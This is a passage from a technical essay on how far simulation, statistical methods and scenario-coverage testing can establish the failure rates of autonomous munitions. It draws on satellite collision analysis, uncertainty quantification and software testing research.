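where $\epsilon(N_{\text{real}})$ is the mismatch that remains between the estimated and the true characteristics of the real system, given $N_{\text{real}}$ real samples. The constant $L_c$ limits how fast the cost can change as the mismatch grows. For a drone in wind, $L_c$ may be small enough for the bound to be useful. For a recognition program that a small change in the image can fool, it may be so large that the bound permits any failure rate.

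A single error limit for all conditions can also be larger than necessary for some of them, because a simulator may be accurate in level flight and poor in a steep dive. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore uses a limit that varies with the system's state and control input. But this limit applies to the gap between a simple mathematical model and a more detailed simulator, so testers would still need evidence about the gap between that simulator and the hardware.

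An enemy's behaviour is the hardest part to bound, because no physical law rules out a new decoy. Coley, Fulker and McConachie, who work for companies that build simulators and defence equipment, compare military systems with driverless cars in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (2019). They expect military sensors to need more complex models and describe the tactics of opposing forces as a new area of complexity. A margin argument may therefore show that a munition will stay inside its area, yet give no bound on how often it attacks the wrong vehicle there.

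### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model discrepancy

When engineers cannot prove a limit on the simulator's error, they can try to estimate the error from live trials. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave it a term of its own. In a simplified form, a real measurement $z$ under conditions $x$ is

$$z(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \text{measurement error}.$$

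Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output, $\theta$ is its adjustable settings, such as the munition's drag, and $\delta(x)$ is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best settings. Engineers often adjust $\theta$ until the simulator matches the live trials, then treat the simulator as correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead modeled $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, whose estimates become less certain as conditions get further from those of the live trials.

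Suppose the simulated munition stays 100 metres inside its boundary. In the conditions of the live flights, the simulator overstates this margin by an average of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The real margin is then about 60 metres, or six standard deviations, and a bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. In wind much stronger than in any live flight, the analyst has no nearby data and falls back on a starting assumption about the simulator's error, perhaps an average of zero with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The same simulated margin then gives a failure probability of 31 per cent.

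Neither figure is a measurement. The one in a billion depends on the bell curve being accurate six standard deviations from its centre, and a few dozen flights are too few to check that. The 31 per cent comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of 200 metres.

Live trials may also fail to separate $\theta$ from $\delta$. If the real munition lands 50 metres short, the modelled drag may be too low or the simulator may omit a downdraught near the ground. Either explanation fits the trials, but they predict different errors at another altitude. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is still better than adjusting the settings and assuming no error, because it at least makes the prediction less certain where there are no data. The method covers only quantities the testers measure, so a discrepancy in landing position contains no information about satellite dishes.

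### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

A simulator can reduce the number of live trials needed to estimate a weapon's average performance, even if the simulator is inaccurate. It only needs to do well in roughly the same trials as the real weapon. Suppose a drone's navigation error over 50 matched trials averages 12 metres in reality and 9 in simulation. If the simulated error averages 8 metres over thousands of further runs, the 50 trials were probably a little harder than usual, and the testers can lower their estimate of 12.

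This technique is called control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and driverless cars. With $n$ matched trials, real results $F_i$, simulated results $G_i$ and $k$ further simulated results $G'_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

where $\beta$ determines how strongly the simulated results count. With the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

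$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With very many simulated runs, the last factor approaches $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.9 then makes each live trial worth about five, while a correlation of 0.5 makes it worth only 1.33.

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. It averages many simulated results, then corrects that average by adding the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched trials. Badithela and colleagues used it to test robot arms that pick up objects, with scores from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. For one control program, 60 matched trials and 700 further simulated objects reduced the width of a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each matched trial averaged results from five starting positions, so the 60 trials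 required 300 real attempts.

The table compares results from both groups.

| What the testers measured | Matched trials | Correlation | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real drives alone |
| Four-legged robot's error in following speed commands (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3 per cent lower |
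| Robot arm trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25 per cent of real trials saved |
| Robot arm trained on seven objects, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20 per cent of real trials saved |
| The same arm, three easier starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows come from the same robot and simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position removed almost all the correlation, because the simulator predicted the difference between the hard position and the easy ones but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. A weapon's simulator could likewise look accurate in a test that mixes easy and very hard scenes but be of little use for predicting the rare failures in easy ones.

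Testers can sometimes raise a low correlation. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the four-legged robot's 200 matched trials to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the speed command. The correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.62, and the variance fell by about 6 per cent even with 50 fewer trials left for the estimate. *X4Val* (2026) trains such a predictor on data from other platforms and software versions, so it does not need matched trials. Chen and Weng note that its guarantee holds only as the number of samples becomes very large, and live firings are unlikely to provide that many.

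### Why these methods help less with rare failures

Luo and colleagues state that rare, severe outcomes are outside the focus of their method. If a weapon's real and simulated failure rates are both 1 in 10,000, and the simulated weapon fails in 90 per cent of the scenarios in which the real one does, the correlation between their results (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) is about 0.9. Estimating the real rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would then take a million live trials without a simulator and about 190,000 with one.

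The testers would also need to know the correlation. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 97 per cent chance that 300 matched trials will contain no real failure, in which case the correlation cannot be estimated. Worse, the measured variance is then zero, so the control variate formula gives a confidence interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero.

Badithela and colleagues criticise control variates for a more general form of this problem. The method estimates the variance from the trials, and that estimate may be too low when the sample is small, so the stated confidence level isn't guaranteed. When they used one simulator to predict the results of another, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulated runs. Their own method guarantees its confidence level for any number of trials. But even if none of the $n$ matched trials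 shows a difference between the real and the simulated weapon, its upper bound on the rate of missed failures can't be lower than about $3/n$.

Chen and Weng's method, which lets simulators influence the analysis without counting their results as evidence, has the same limit. For each possible failure rate $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against $\mu$ before every live trial. If the result is $y$, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

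$$1 + \lambda(y - \mu).$$

The stake $\lambda$ comes from a large set of simulators, and the method gives more weight to those that have predicted earlier trials well. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, so the testers can rule out any $\mu$ for which the gambler's wealth reaches 20. This holds however bad the simulators are, because bad simulators only lead to bad bets. The testers can also check the result after every trial and stop when they like.

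Chen and Weng report intervals about 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods across synthetic data and tests of three kinds of robot. The reduction was about 32 per cent with 30 or fewer trials and about 10 per cent with ten or fewer.

For a weapon that never fails in its trials, however, even perfect bets cannot improve on the $3/n$ rule. The wealth must never become negative, so the largest stake against a rate that is too high is $\lambda = -1/(1-\mu)$. A trial without a failure ($y = 0$) then multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-\mu)$. After $n$ clean trials the testers can rule out $\mu$ if

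$$\frac{1}{(1-\mu)^n} \ge 20, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad (1-\mu)^n \le 0.05.$$

This is the zero-failure formula again, so the method needs as many clean trials as before.

### Testing new software with the old version's records

Another way to reduce the number of live trials is to use records of an earlier version that has already proved safe. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, do this for robots whose software chooses actions at random with known probabilities. Engineers train the new version in a simulator but decide whether to deploy it using only real runs of the old one. They reweight these runs as in importance sampling, so if the new version is twice as likely as the old one to take a risky turn, the harm that followed that turn counts double.

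The quality of the simulator then does not affect the guarantee. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more real data to pass, or never pass. Tangri and Calliess also allow an unlimited series of updates by dividing the permitted chance of error among them. In the simplest version, with a total of 5 per cent, the first update gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.83 and the third about 0.42, and the sum never exceeds 5.

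This method would be attractive for weapons because their software changes often, but it requires the old version to have tried everything the new one might do. It also assumes a known ceiling on the multiplied weights, and can underestimate the harm if they exceed it. Recognition software usually makes the same decision every time it sees the same image, so the old version might never have attacked a lorry carrying a satellite dish, while the new one always would. The weight for that attack would then be infinite, and the records would contain no example of what would follow.

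### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The US Department of Defense has already relied on a simulator to judge a major weapon system, the F-35 fighter. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated F-35s against modelled air defences. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) states in its fiscal 2024 annual report that this simulator "enabled adequate testing of the F-35". Testers used it to run realistic scenarios with dense threats that they could not stage in the open air. The resulting test report informed the decision to begin full-rate production in a programme that DOT&E puts at $2 trillion.

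If testers need a simulator because they can't stage a dense air defence in the open air, they also can't run a matched trial against one to check the simulator. They can compare the simulator with live flights against fewer threats, and test its models of individual radars and missiles separately. They then have to argue that the simulator's error does not grow when many threats operate at once, an argument that may be sound but that matched trials cannot confirm.

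DOT&E calls for testers to validate models with live data, including data from training and exercises, and does not treat simulation as a substitute for live evidence. It observes that realistic operational tests routinely reveal new failure modes. In December 2024 the Department issued a new testing policy with five manuals. One of them, DoD Manual 5000.102, covers the verification, validation and accreditation of models for operational and live-fire tests. Verification checks that engineers built the model as they intended, and validation checks how well it matches reality. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is good enough for a particular use.

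Accreditation can therefore be justified for one purpose but not another. A simulator may be good enough to show whether pilots can find and attack a radar, but not good enough to show that an autonomous munition attacks a lorry less than once in 10,000 uses. Finding that a test was adequate also doesn't by itself set an upper limit on a failure rate.

How simulated and real results are compared also matters. Coley and colleagues recommend that developers of simulators for certification show a statistically significant correlation between the two. But a significant correlation can still be weak, and even a strong one may come entirely from common outcomes. Suppose a simulator reproduces every hit and miss in 300 matched firings at tanks. The correlation is perfect, but the firings provide no evidence about what the munition would do if it encountered a bus.

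## How should ignorance be kept apart from chance?

Testers who have only fired a munition at tanks don't know how often it would attack a bus. They also don't know how the wind will blow during the next attack, but that is a different kind of uncertainty. Engineers call uncertainty about the wind aleatory, because it comes from chance variation between one use and the next. Uncertainty about the bus is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more evidence could reduce.

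Uncertainty about gusts and sensor noise is aleatory, or due to chance. Weather records show how often strong gusts occur, but not whether one will hit the next munition. Uncertainty about an enemy decoy that nobody has examined is epistemic, or due to ignorance. The decoy either fools the recognition program or it doesn't, and the result will be much the same in every attack, so capturing one decoy could resolve the uncertainty.

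Whether an uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends partly on the analyst. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define an uncertainty as epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory (chance) otherwise. Gusts are therefore chance to an engineer with only a table of average winds, but partly ignorance to one who could fit the munition with a wind sensor. Similarly, if the enemy is known to have ten types of decoy and uses a different one each day, an analyst may reasonably treat the day's type as chance rather than ignorance.

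PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports a view among nuclear safety analysts that the ambiguity between ignorance and chance is unimportant if it does not affect the decision. For an army that will use a weapon thousands of times, how an uncertainty is classified often does affect the decision, because gusts vary from one use to the next while a weakness to a decoy is present in every use. It is more practical to ask whether a quantity takes a new value in each use than whether it is truly random.

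### The two-level calculation

Ordinary simulation does not keep ignorance and chance apart. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) points out that most computing methods, including Monte Carlo sampling, require a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. An analyst who supplies one for the unknown decoy has treated the decoy as if it varied at random from one attack to the next.

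A two-level calculation avoids this. Let $e$ stand for the quantities that the analyst does not know and $x$ for those that vary by chance. With $m(x,e)$ as the margin by which the weapon avoids failure, the failure probability for one value of $e$ is

$$r(e) = \int \mathbf{1}\{m(x,e) \le 0\}\,Q(dx).$$

An outer loop picks a value of $e$. An inner loop holds it fixed, simulates many engagements with fresh gusts and noise, and records the share that fail. The outer loop then picks another value and repeats. This gives a failure probability for each state of the world that the analyst considers possible. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) uses the Bayesian form of this idea, in which the failure probability is itself uncertain and has a distribution.

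Suppose a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100,000 uses when there are no decoys. The enemy has a new decoy, which may be present in anything from 0 to 2 per cent of uses. When it is present, it may make the munition attack a nearby lorry anything from 0 to 50 per cent of the time. If the outer loop picks 1 per cent and 20 per cent, the inner loop will find a failure rate of about 201 in 100,000. If the analyst gives equal weight to every value in both ranges, 1,000 passes through the outer loop would give roughly these results:

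| Point in the family | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the rates are lower | 10 |
| Half of the rates are lower | 188 |
| Average | 251 |
| 95 per cent of the rates are lower | 702 |

If the analyst ran a single simulation that drew new decoy values for every run, the only result would be the 251. The analyst would not learn that the true rate could easily be a twentieth of that or nearly three times as high, or that capturing a decoy would narrow the range more than another million runs would.

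A million inner runs for each of a thousand outer values add up to a billion simulated engagements, which would take the 1,000 processors in the earlier examples almost two years. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes such double loops as often computationally prohibitive for large systems. When the unknown affects only how often a scenario occurs, testers can run one set of simulations and reweight the results for each outer value, as in importance sampling. If it changes how the weapon behaves, they need new runs or a faster statistical approximation of the simulator.

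Giving every value equal weight is another weakness of the analysis, because it is not a neutral choice. Suppose a second analyst instead gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the failure rate, from 1 to 1,000 in 100,000. The average falls from 251 to about 145 in 100,000, although both analysts have the same information.

### Probability boxes

An analyst who can justify a range, but not how likely each value within it is, can report the range alone. For the decoy, this gives a failure rate between 1 and 1,001 in 100,000. A probability box, or p-box, extends this approach to a quantity that varies by chance but whose distribution is only partly known. For every possible value, it sets a lowest and a highest probability that the quantity is no larger than that value. The true distribution can be any that stays between these limits. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using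 multi-level meta-models* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) distinguishes parametric p-boxes, in which the analyst knows the shape of the distribution but not its parameters, from free ones, in which any shape between the limits is possible.

Suppose a munition's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Its sight may also be misaligned, which would shift every shot to the right by the same amount, between 0 and 10 metres. A house stands 30 to 40 metres to the right of the target. The chance of landing in that strip depends on what the analyst assumes about the misalignment.

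| Assumption | Landings in the strip per 1,000 firings |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, shift unknown (parametric p-box) | 1.3 to 21 |
| Any distribution within the same limits (free p-box) | 0 to 23 |
| Bell curve, equal weight on every shift (Bayesian average) | 7.7 |

The Bayesian average is a single number, which is convenient for comparing options, but it depends on the weights. A p-box needs no weights, so it cannot show whether 2 in 1,000 is more likely than 20 in 1,000. Its upper limit also depends on the range put into it. If the sight could be 20 metres out of line, the limit of 21 in 1,000 would be far too low. When analysts know very little, a p-box that reflects their knowledge may run from almost 0 to almost 1, which does not help anyone decide whether to use the weapon.

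### What an average hides about a fleet

An analyst is 95 per cent sure that a weapon fails once in a million uses, but sees a 5 per cent chance that some undiscovered weakness makes it fail once in 100. The average rate is

$$0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times 10^{-2} \approx 5 \text{ in } 10{,}000.$$

Almost all of this risk comes from the 5 per cent. For a single use, the weapon is as risky as one whose failure rate is known to be 5 in 10,000, so a commander firing only one has no reason to prefer either. The two differ when an army uses 1,000 of them with the same software.

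| Over 1,000 uses | Rate known to be 5 in 10,000 | 95% sure of 1 in a million, 5% chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 39% | 5% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | Less than 1 in a billion | 2.7% |

With the known rate, the army will probably have no failures or one. With the uncertain rate, it will most likely have none, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a weapon that will fail about ten times. This is because either every copy has the weakness or none does. If the weakness were instead a manufacturing defect that affected each weapon independently with a probability of 5 per cent, about 50 of the 1,000 weapons would be defective, and the chance of at least one failure would again be 39 per cent.

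The variance of the number of failures $N$ in $n$ uses shows how the two kinds of uncertainty grow:

$$\text{Var}(N) = n\,\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)] + n^2\,\text{Var}(r).$$

The first term comes from chance and grows in proportion to the number of uses. The second comes from not knowing the rate $r$ and grows with the square of the number of uses. In the example, the terms are about 0.5 and 4.7 for 1,000 uses, and about 5 and 475 for 10,000. The luck of individual attacks therefore averages out in a larger fleet, but an error shared across the fleet does more damage.

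The army can reduce its ignorance by testing, whereas no number of clean trials would lower a failure rate that was truly known. If the weapon completes 299 representative trials without a failure, the analyst's probability that it has the weakness falls from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent, and the average failure rate falls from 500 in a million to about 27 in a million. A failure is far more informative than a clean trial, since just one should raise the probability of the weakness from 5 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

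An army that uses the weapons one at a time and withdraws them all after the first failure would therefore expect only about 0.05 failures instead of 0.5. With the known rate, stopping after one failure would reduce the expected number only to 0.39, and the army would have given up the weapon without learning anything new about it. But an army that launches all 1,000 in one night has no time to stop. Stopping also requires the army to notice the failure, which may be difficult if the only witnesses are on the ground in enemy territory. A software update sent to every weapon could also introduce a new weakness into the whole fleet at once.

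Chance can also produce many failures together if the weapons share their surroundings. Suppose an army launches ten salvos of 100 munitions each, and in one salvo in 2,000, all 100 munitions mistake the same convoy for a target. The failure rate per use is known to be 5 in 10,000, and the expected number of failures is still 0.5. But there is only a 0.5 per cent chance of any failure, and if any occur, there will probably be 100. Testers who simulate each munition on its own would get the rate right but miss the possibility of 100 wrong attacks from one salvo.

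### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Analysts can include only the kinds of ignorance they have thought of in an outer loop. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered the chance that the whole calculation is unsound. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and the feared creation of black holes in particle accelerators, where experts report extremely small probabilities. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument behind a report is sound. If the probability of catastrophe is $p_{\text{sound}}$ when the argument is sound and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ when it is not, the overall probability is

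$$s\,p_{\text{sound}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{flawed}}.$$

An expert report provides only $p_{\text{sound}}$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In one example, this is one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is nearly reliable enough for that number to be the actual probability.

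Ord and colleagues supported their estimate with evidence about how often experts make mistakes. One statistical study suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

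These rates don't transfer directly to weapons. A team that certifies a weapon may check its work more carefully than the author of a typical paper, and most errors are too small to matter. But the Java bug resembles the kind of error that would matter in a weapon simulator, because it caused no trouble until someone used the code under unusual conditions.

The argument can be unsound because of its theory, its model or its calculation. Ord and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each is adequate:

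$$s = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

For a simulated munition, the theory $T$ would include optics and the laws of flight, the model $M$ would include the simulated lorries, jammers and weather, and the calculation $C$ would include the code and the labels that mark each object as a target or not. Suppose an assessor gives these probabilities of 99.9, 95 and 99 per cent of being sound, so that the whole argument is sound with a probability of about 94 per cent. If 30 million clean runs have put the failure rate at 1 in 10 million, and the assessor thinks it would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were unsound, the average failure rate, weighted by these probabilities, is about 6 in 100,000, or 600 times the simulated figure. Running ten times as many simulations would hardly change this average.

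Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is extremely low, a flawed calculation is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, since almost any other value would be higher. They accept that in general a flawed calculation might just as well have overstated the risk. The effect matters little for moderate probabilities, where it might change a reported 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. If a weapon fails once in 100 simulated uses, the possibility of an unsound argument is therefore a minor worry compared with the failures that testers have already seen.

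Another objection is that every argument might contain a flaw, so no calculation could justify confidence. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps, because both would have to be flawed. Two teams could likewise build separate simulators for the same weapon. But if both teams rely on the same intelligence about enemy vehicles, they may leave out the same decoy, much as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

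The greatest difficulty is estimating $p_{\text{flawed}}$, the failure rate if the argument is unsound. In the munition example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the average to about 7 in 10 million, while changing it to 1 in 10 raises the average to 6 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues give a good reason not to accept "1 in 10 million" as the chance of a wrong attack, but not a reliable number to replace it. Matched trials can partly fill this gap, because they put an upper bound on the real failure rate in the conditions tested.

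### When worse data make a collision look less likely

Averaging over ignorance can also make a risk look small when it is only poorly known. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines close approaches between satellites and other objects in orbit. Operators use tracking data to predict how far apart the two objects will pass and to calculate the probability of a collision. When this probability exceeds a threshold, typically 1 in 10,000, they consider moving the satellite.

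In a simplified version, the prediction has a bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of two directions, and the objects collide if they pass within a distance $R$. The calculated probability is highest when the prediction is a direct hit, and even then it is only

$$1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, give an example with $R$ at 10 metres and $\sigma$ at 100 metres. The highest collision probability the formula can give is then about 0.5 per cent. They simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on a direct collision course. In 2 per cent of them the calculated probability was below 1 in 10,000, so an operator who used that threshold would have dismissed the danger. If $\sigma$ were 1,000 metres, the formula could never give more than 1 in 20,000, and the operator would dismiss every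 collision.

Satellite analysts call this probability dilution. Poor data spread the predicted position over a large area, so little of the probability falls within the small circle where a collision would occur. The probability of no collision is then high, because the probabilities of collision and no collision must add up to 1.

The same thing can happen with a weapon. Suppose a drone measures the position of a bus with an error of 100 metres in each direction, and a munition would destroy the bus if it landed within 10 metres. The calculated chance of hitting the bus is at most 0.5 per cent, even if the bus is exactly at the aim point. If the army switches to a drone with an error of 1,000 metres, the calculated chance falls to at most 1 in 20,000, although the bus is in just as much danger.

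Scatter in the munition's flight differs from measurement error because it changes where the munition lands. If the bus is at the aim point, random gusts make a hit less likely. *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same contrast for satellites. A random push from its thrusters can take a satellite off a collision course, but adding noise to the tracking data doesn't change the satellite's path. An analyst who combines gusts and measurement error in one bell curve loses this distinction.

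### The theorem and the replies to it

Balch and colleagues proved that satellite tracking is a special case of something more general. Their theorem concerns any method that represents knowledge of an unknown quantity as an ordinary probability distribution with a bounded density. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, set it out as follows. Whatever the true value $\theta$ is, and however close to 1 the levels $1-\alpha$ and $p$ are, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

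$$P\big(\text{the method gives } A \text{ a probability of at least } 1-\alpha\big) \ge p.$$

There is always a false statement to which the method will almost always give a probability close to 1. The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. A distribution with bounded density gives this interval very little probability, so it gives a very high probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside it.

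Stated like this, the theorem is less alarming than its name. A reply to the LessWrong post compares it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been right to think the bullet would almost certainly land outside that circle. Carmichael and Williams agree that the existence of such false statements is a concern only when one of them is about something people care about, such as "the satellites will not collide". They found the worst cases when the quantity of interest was a non-linear function of several unknowns, such as a product or a ratio. A distance is also non-linear, and so is a weapon's failure rate when analysts calculate it by multiplying an uncertain chance of meeting a bus by an uncertain chance of mistaking it for a target.

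Bayesians reply that a low probability is correct when one knows very little. Most pairs of objects in orbit never collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should think a collision unlikely. Suppose that in a million close approaches the other object is equally likely to pass anywhere within 2 kilometres of the satellite, and that a collision requires it to pass within 10 metres. About 25 of the approaches will then end in a collision. An operator with no further tracking data would give each approach a probability of 1 in 40,000, which is right on average. But the operator would dismiss all million approaches, including the 25 that end in a collision.

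Both sides can therefore be right, because they measure different things. The Bayesian figure is the share of dismissed approaches that end in a collision, while Balch and colleagues were concerned with the share of collisions that operators dismiss. For an army, the corresponding figures are the share of approved attacks that will hit a bus and, among attacks that would hit a bus, the share it will approve. Neither can be calculated from the other without knowing how often buses are near targets.

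The Bayesian figure also depends on a realistic prior. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) shows that the usual collision formula gives a Bayesian probability only if the analyst starts by giving every position on an infinite plane equal weight, which amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. Elkantassi and Davison see dilution as the normal behaviour of an estimate made from noisy data, not as a paradox. A better prior could come from records of past approaches, and Carpenter and colleagues describe how to build one. But they also found that results from a flat prior limited to a realistic volume of space supported the usual infinite version, so the prior's infinite extent alone doesn't explain the missed collisions. A new weapon in a new war may have no comparable records from which to build a prior.

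Confidence limits do not become more reassuring as the data get worse. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) simulated two satellites that would only just collide. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method gave a higher and higher probability that they would miss. A confidence distribution, which collects the confidence limits for every level into one curve, wrongly gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss for only 5 per cent of the data sets, however much noise there was. The zero-failure limit on a weapon's failure rate likewise rises when there is less evidence, from about 3 per cent after 100 clean trials to 26 per cent after ten.

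For the bus, an army could require that the aim point be more than 10 metres outside a 95 per cent confidence region around the measured position. The munition would then have to be aimed at least 255 metres from where the bus appears to be if the error is 100 metres, and about 2.5 kilometres away if the error is 1,000 metres. An army with a poor drone would have to call off more attacks, but it would approve no more than 5 per cent of the attacks in which the bus was really within 10 metres of the aim point.

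NASA's satellite analysts rejected a similar rule because it would require many more manoeuvres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept that a low probability from poor data is no guarantee of safety. They compare it with knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, probably not side by side, though nobody has checked. In a sample of about 11,000 close approaches, the usual threshold, applied two days beforehand, would have required 48 manoeuvres among the poorly tracked cases, while a rule based on 95 per cent confidence regions would have required 364. Manoeuvres can fail and can interrupt a satellite's work. Satellites already face a much larger risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95 per cent of the objects that could destroy them. Hejduk and colleagues therefore recommend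 moving a satellite only when the data give good reason to.

Their reasoning is harder to apply to a weapon. A satellite operator who does nothing leaves an existing danger in place, whereas an army that attacks on poor data creates the danger to the bus. Soldiers may still die if the army holds fire and the target is about to attack them.

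## What can scenario coverage say about conditions nobody listed?

Analysts can simulate a condition they have thought of, such as a bus near the aim point, and give it a probability, even if they misjudge it. They cannot do either for a condition that never occurred to them, such as the satellite dishes in the example of the radar-hunting munition. Running the same simulator more times does not help with such conditions, so testers try to show that they have examined nearly everything the weapon could meet.

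Scenario coverage is the extent to which tests have examined the possible conditions and their combinations, whereas code coverage is the share of a program's source code that runs during the tests. A typical recognition network does the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of a tank can produce 100 per cent code coverage even though the testers have tried only one scene. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, code coverage does not necessarily show whether testing of the whole system is adequate.

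The guidebook lists about ten weather factors, including humidity, sun angle and visibility. It adds terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces, and estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions. Twenty factors with three values each give 3.5 billion combinations, and 25 such factors give 847 billion. At a minute per run, the 1,000 processors in the earlier examples would need almost seven years for 3.5 billion runs and about 1,900 years for a trillion. Testers can go faster with a simpler simulator, but the Department of Defense notes that methods able to examine so many circumstances rely on simplifications that make them less accurate.

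### Combinatorial testing

Testers who use combinatorial testing cover every combination of a few factors at a time, rather than every combination of all the factors. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and if each factor has three values, there are 1,710 pairs of values to cover. Each run sets all 20 factors and so covers 190 pairs of values, so a few dozen runs can cover them all.

In general, $k$ factors with $v$ values each have $\binom{k}{t}v^t$ combinations of $t$ factors. A random run contains any particular one with probability $v^{-t}$, so after $N$ random runs the expected number still missing is

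$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t\left(1-v^{-t}\right)^N.$$

When this number is below 1, at least one set of $N$ runs must contain every combination. The table applies the formula to 20 factors with three values each. A careful design needs fewer runs.

| Factors covered at a time | Combinations to cover | Runs that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,710 | 64 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 274 |
| 6 | 28 million | about 12,500 |
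| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |

The case for testing combinations of no more than six conditions comes from ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none required more than six. If a simulated weapon failed the same way, 12,500 runs would expose every type of failure that the listed values can produce.

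Programmers write ordinary software as branches that each usually check only a few conditions. A weapon's recognition network combines thousands of pixel values at once, so there is less reason to expect its errors to depend on only a few factors. The share of test runs that fail also doesn't estimate the failure rate in war, because testers choose the runs without regard to how often each combination of conditions occurs there.

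The method depends above all on the list of factors. If the list omits satellite dishes, no lorry in any of the 12,500 runs will have one. Adding dishes as a 21st factor would take only about 250 more runs, so the difficulty is in thinking to include them.

Even a list that names every object can be incomplete. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A list with entries for "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" does not distinguish these scenes. A list for an autonomous weapon with entries for "soldier", "rifle" and "pile of rifles"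 would likewise not distinguish a soldier collecting a rifle from one surrendering it.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

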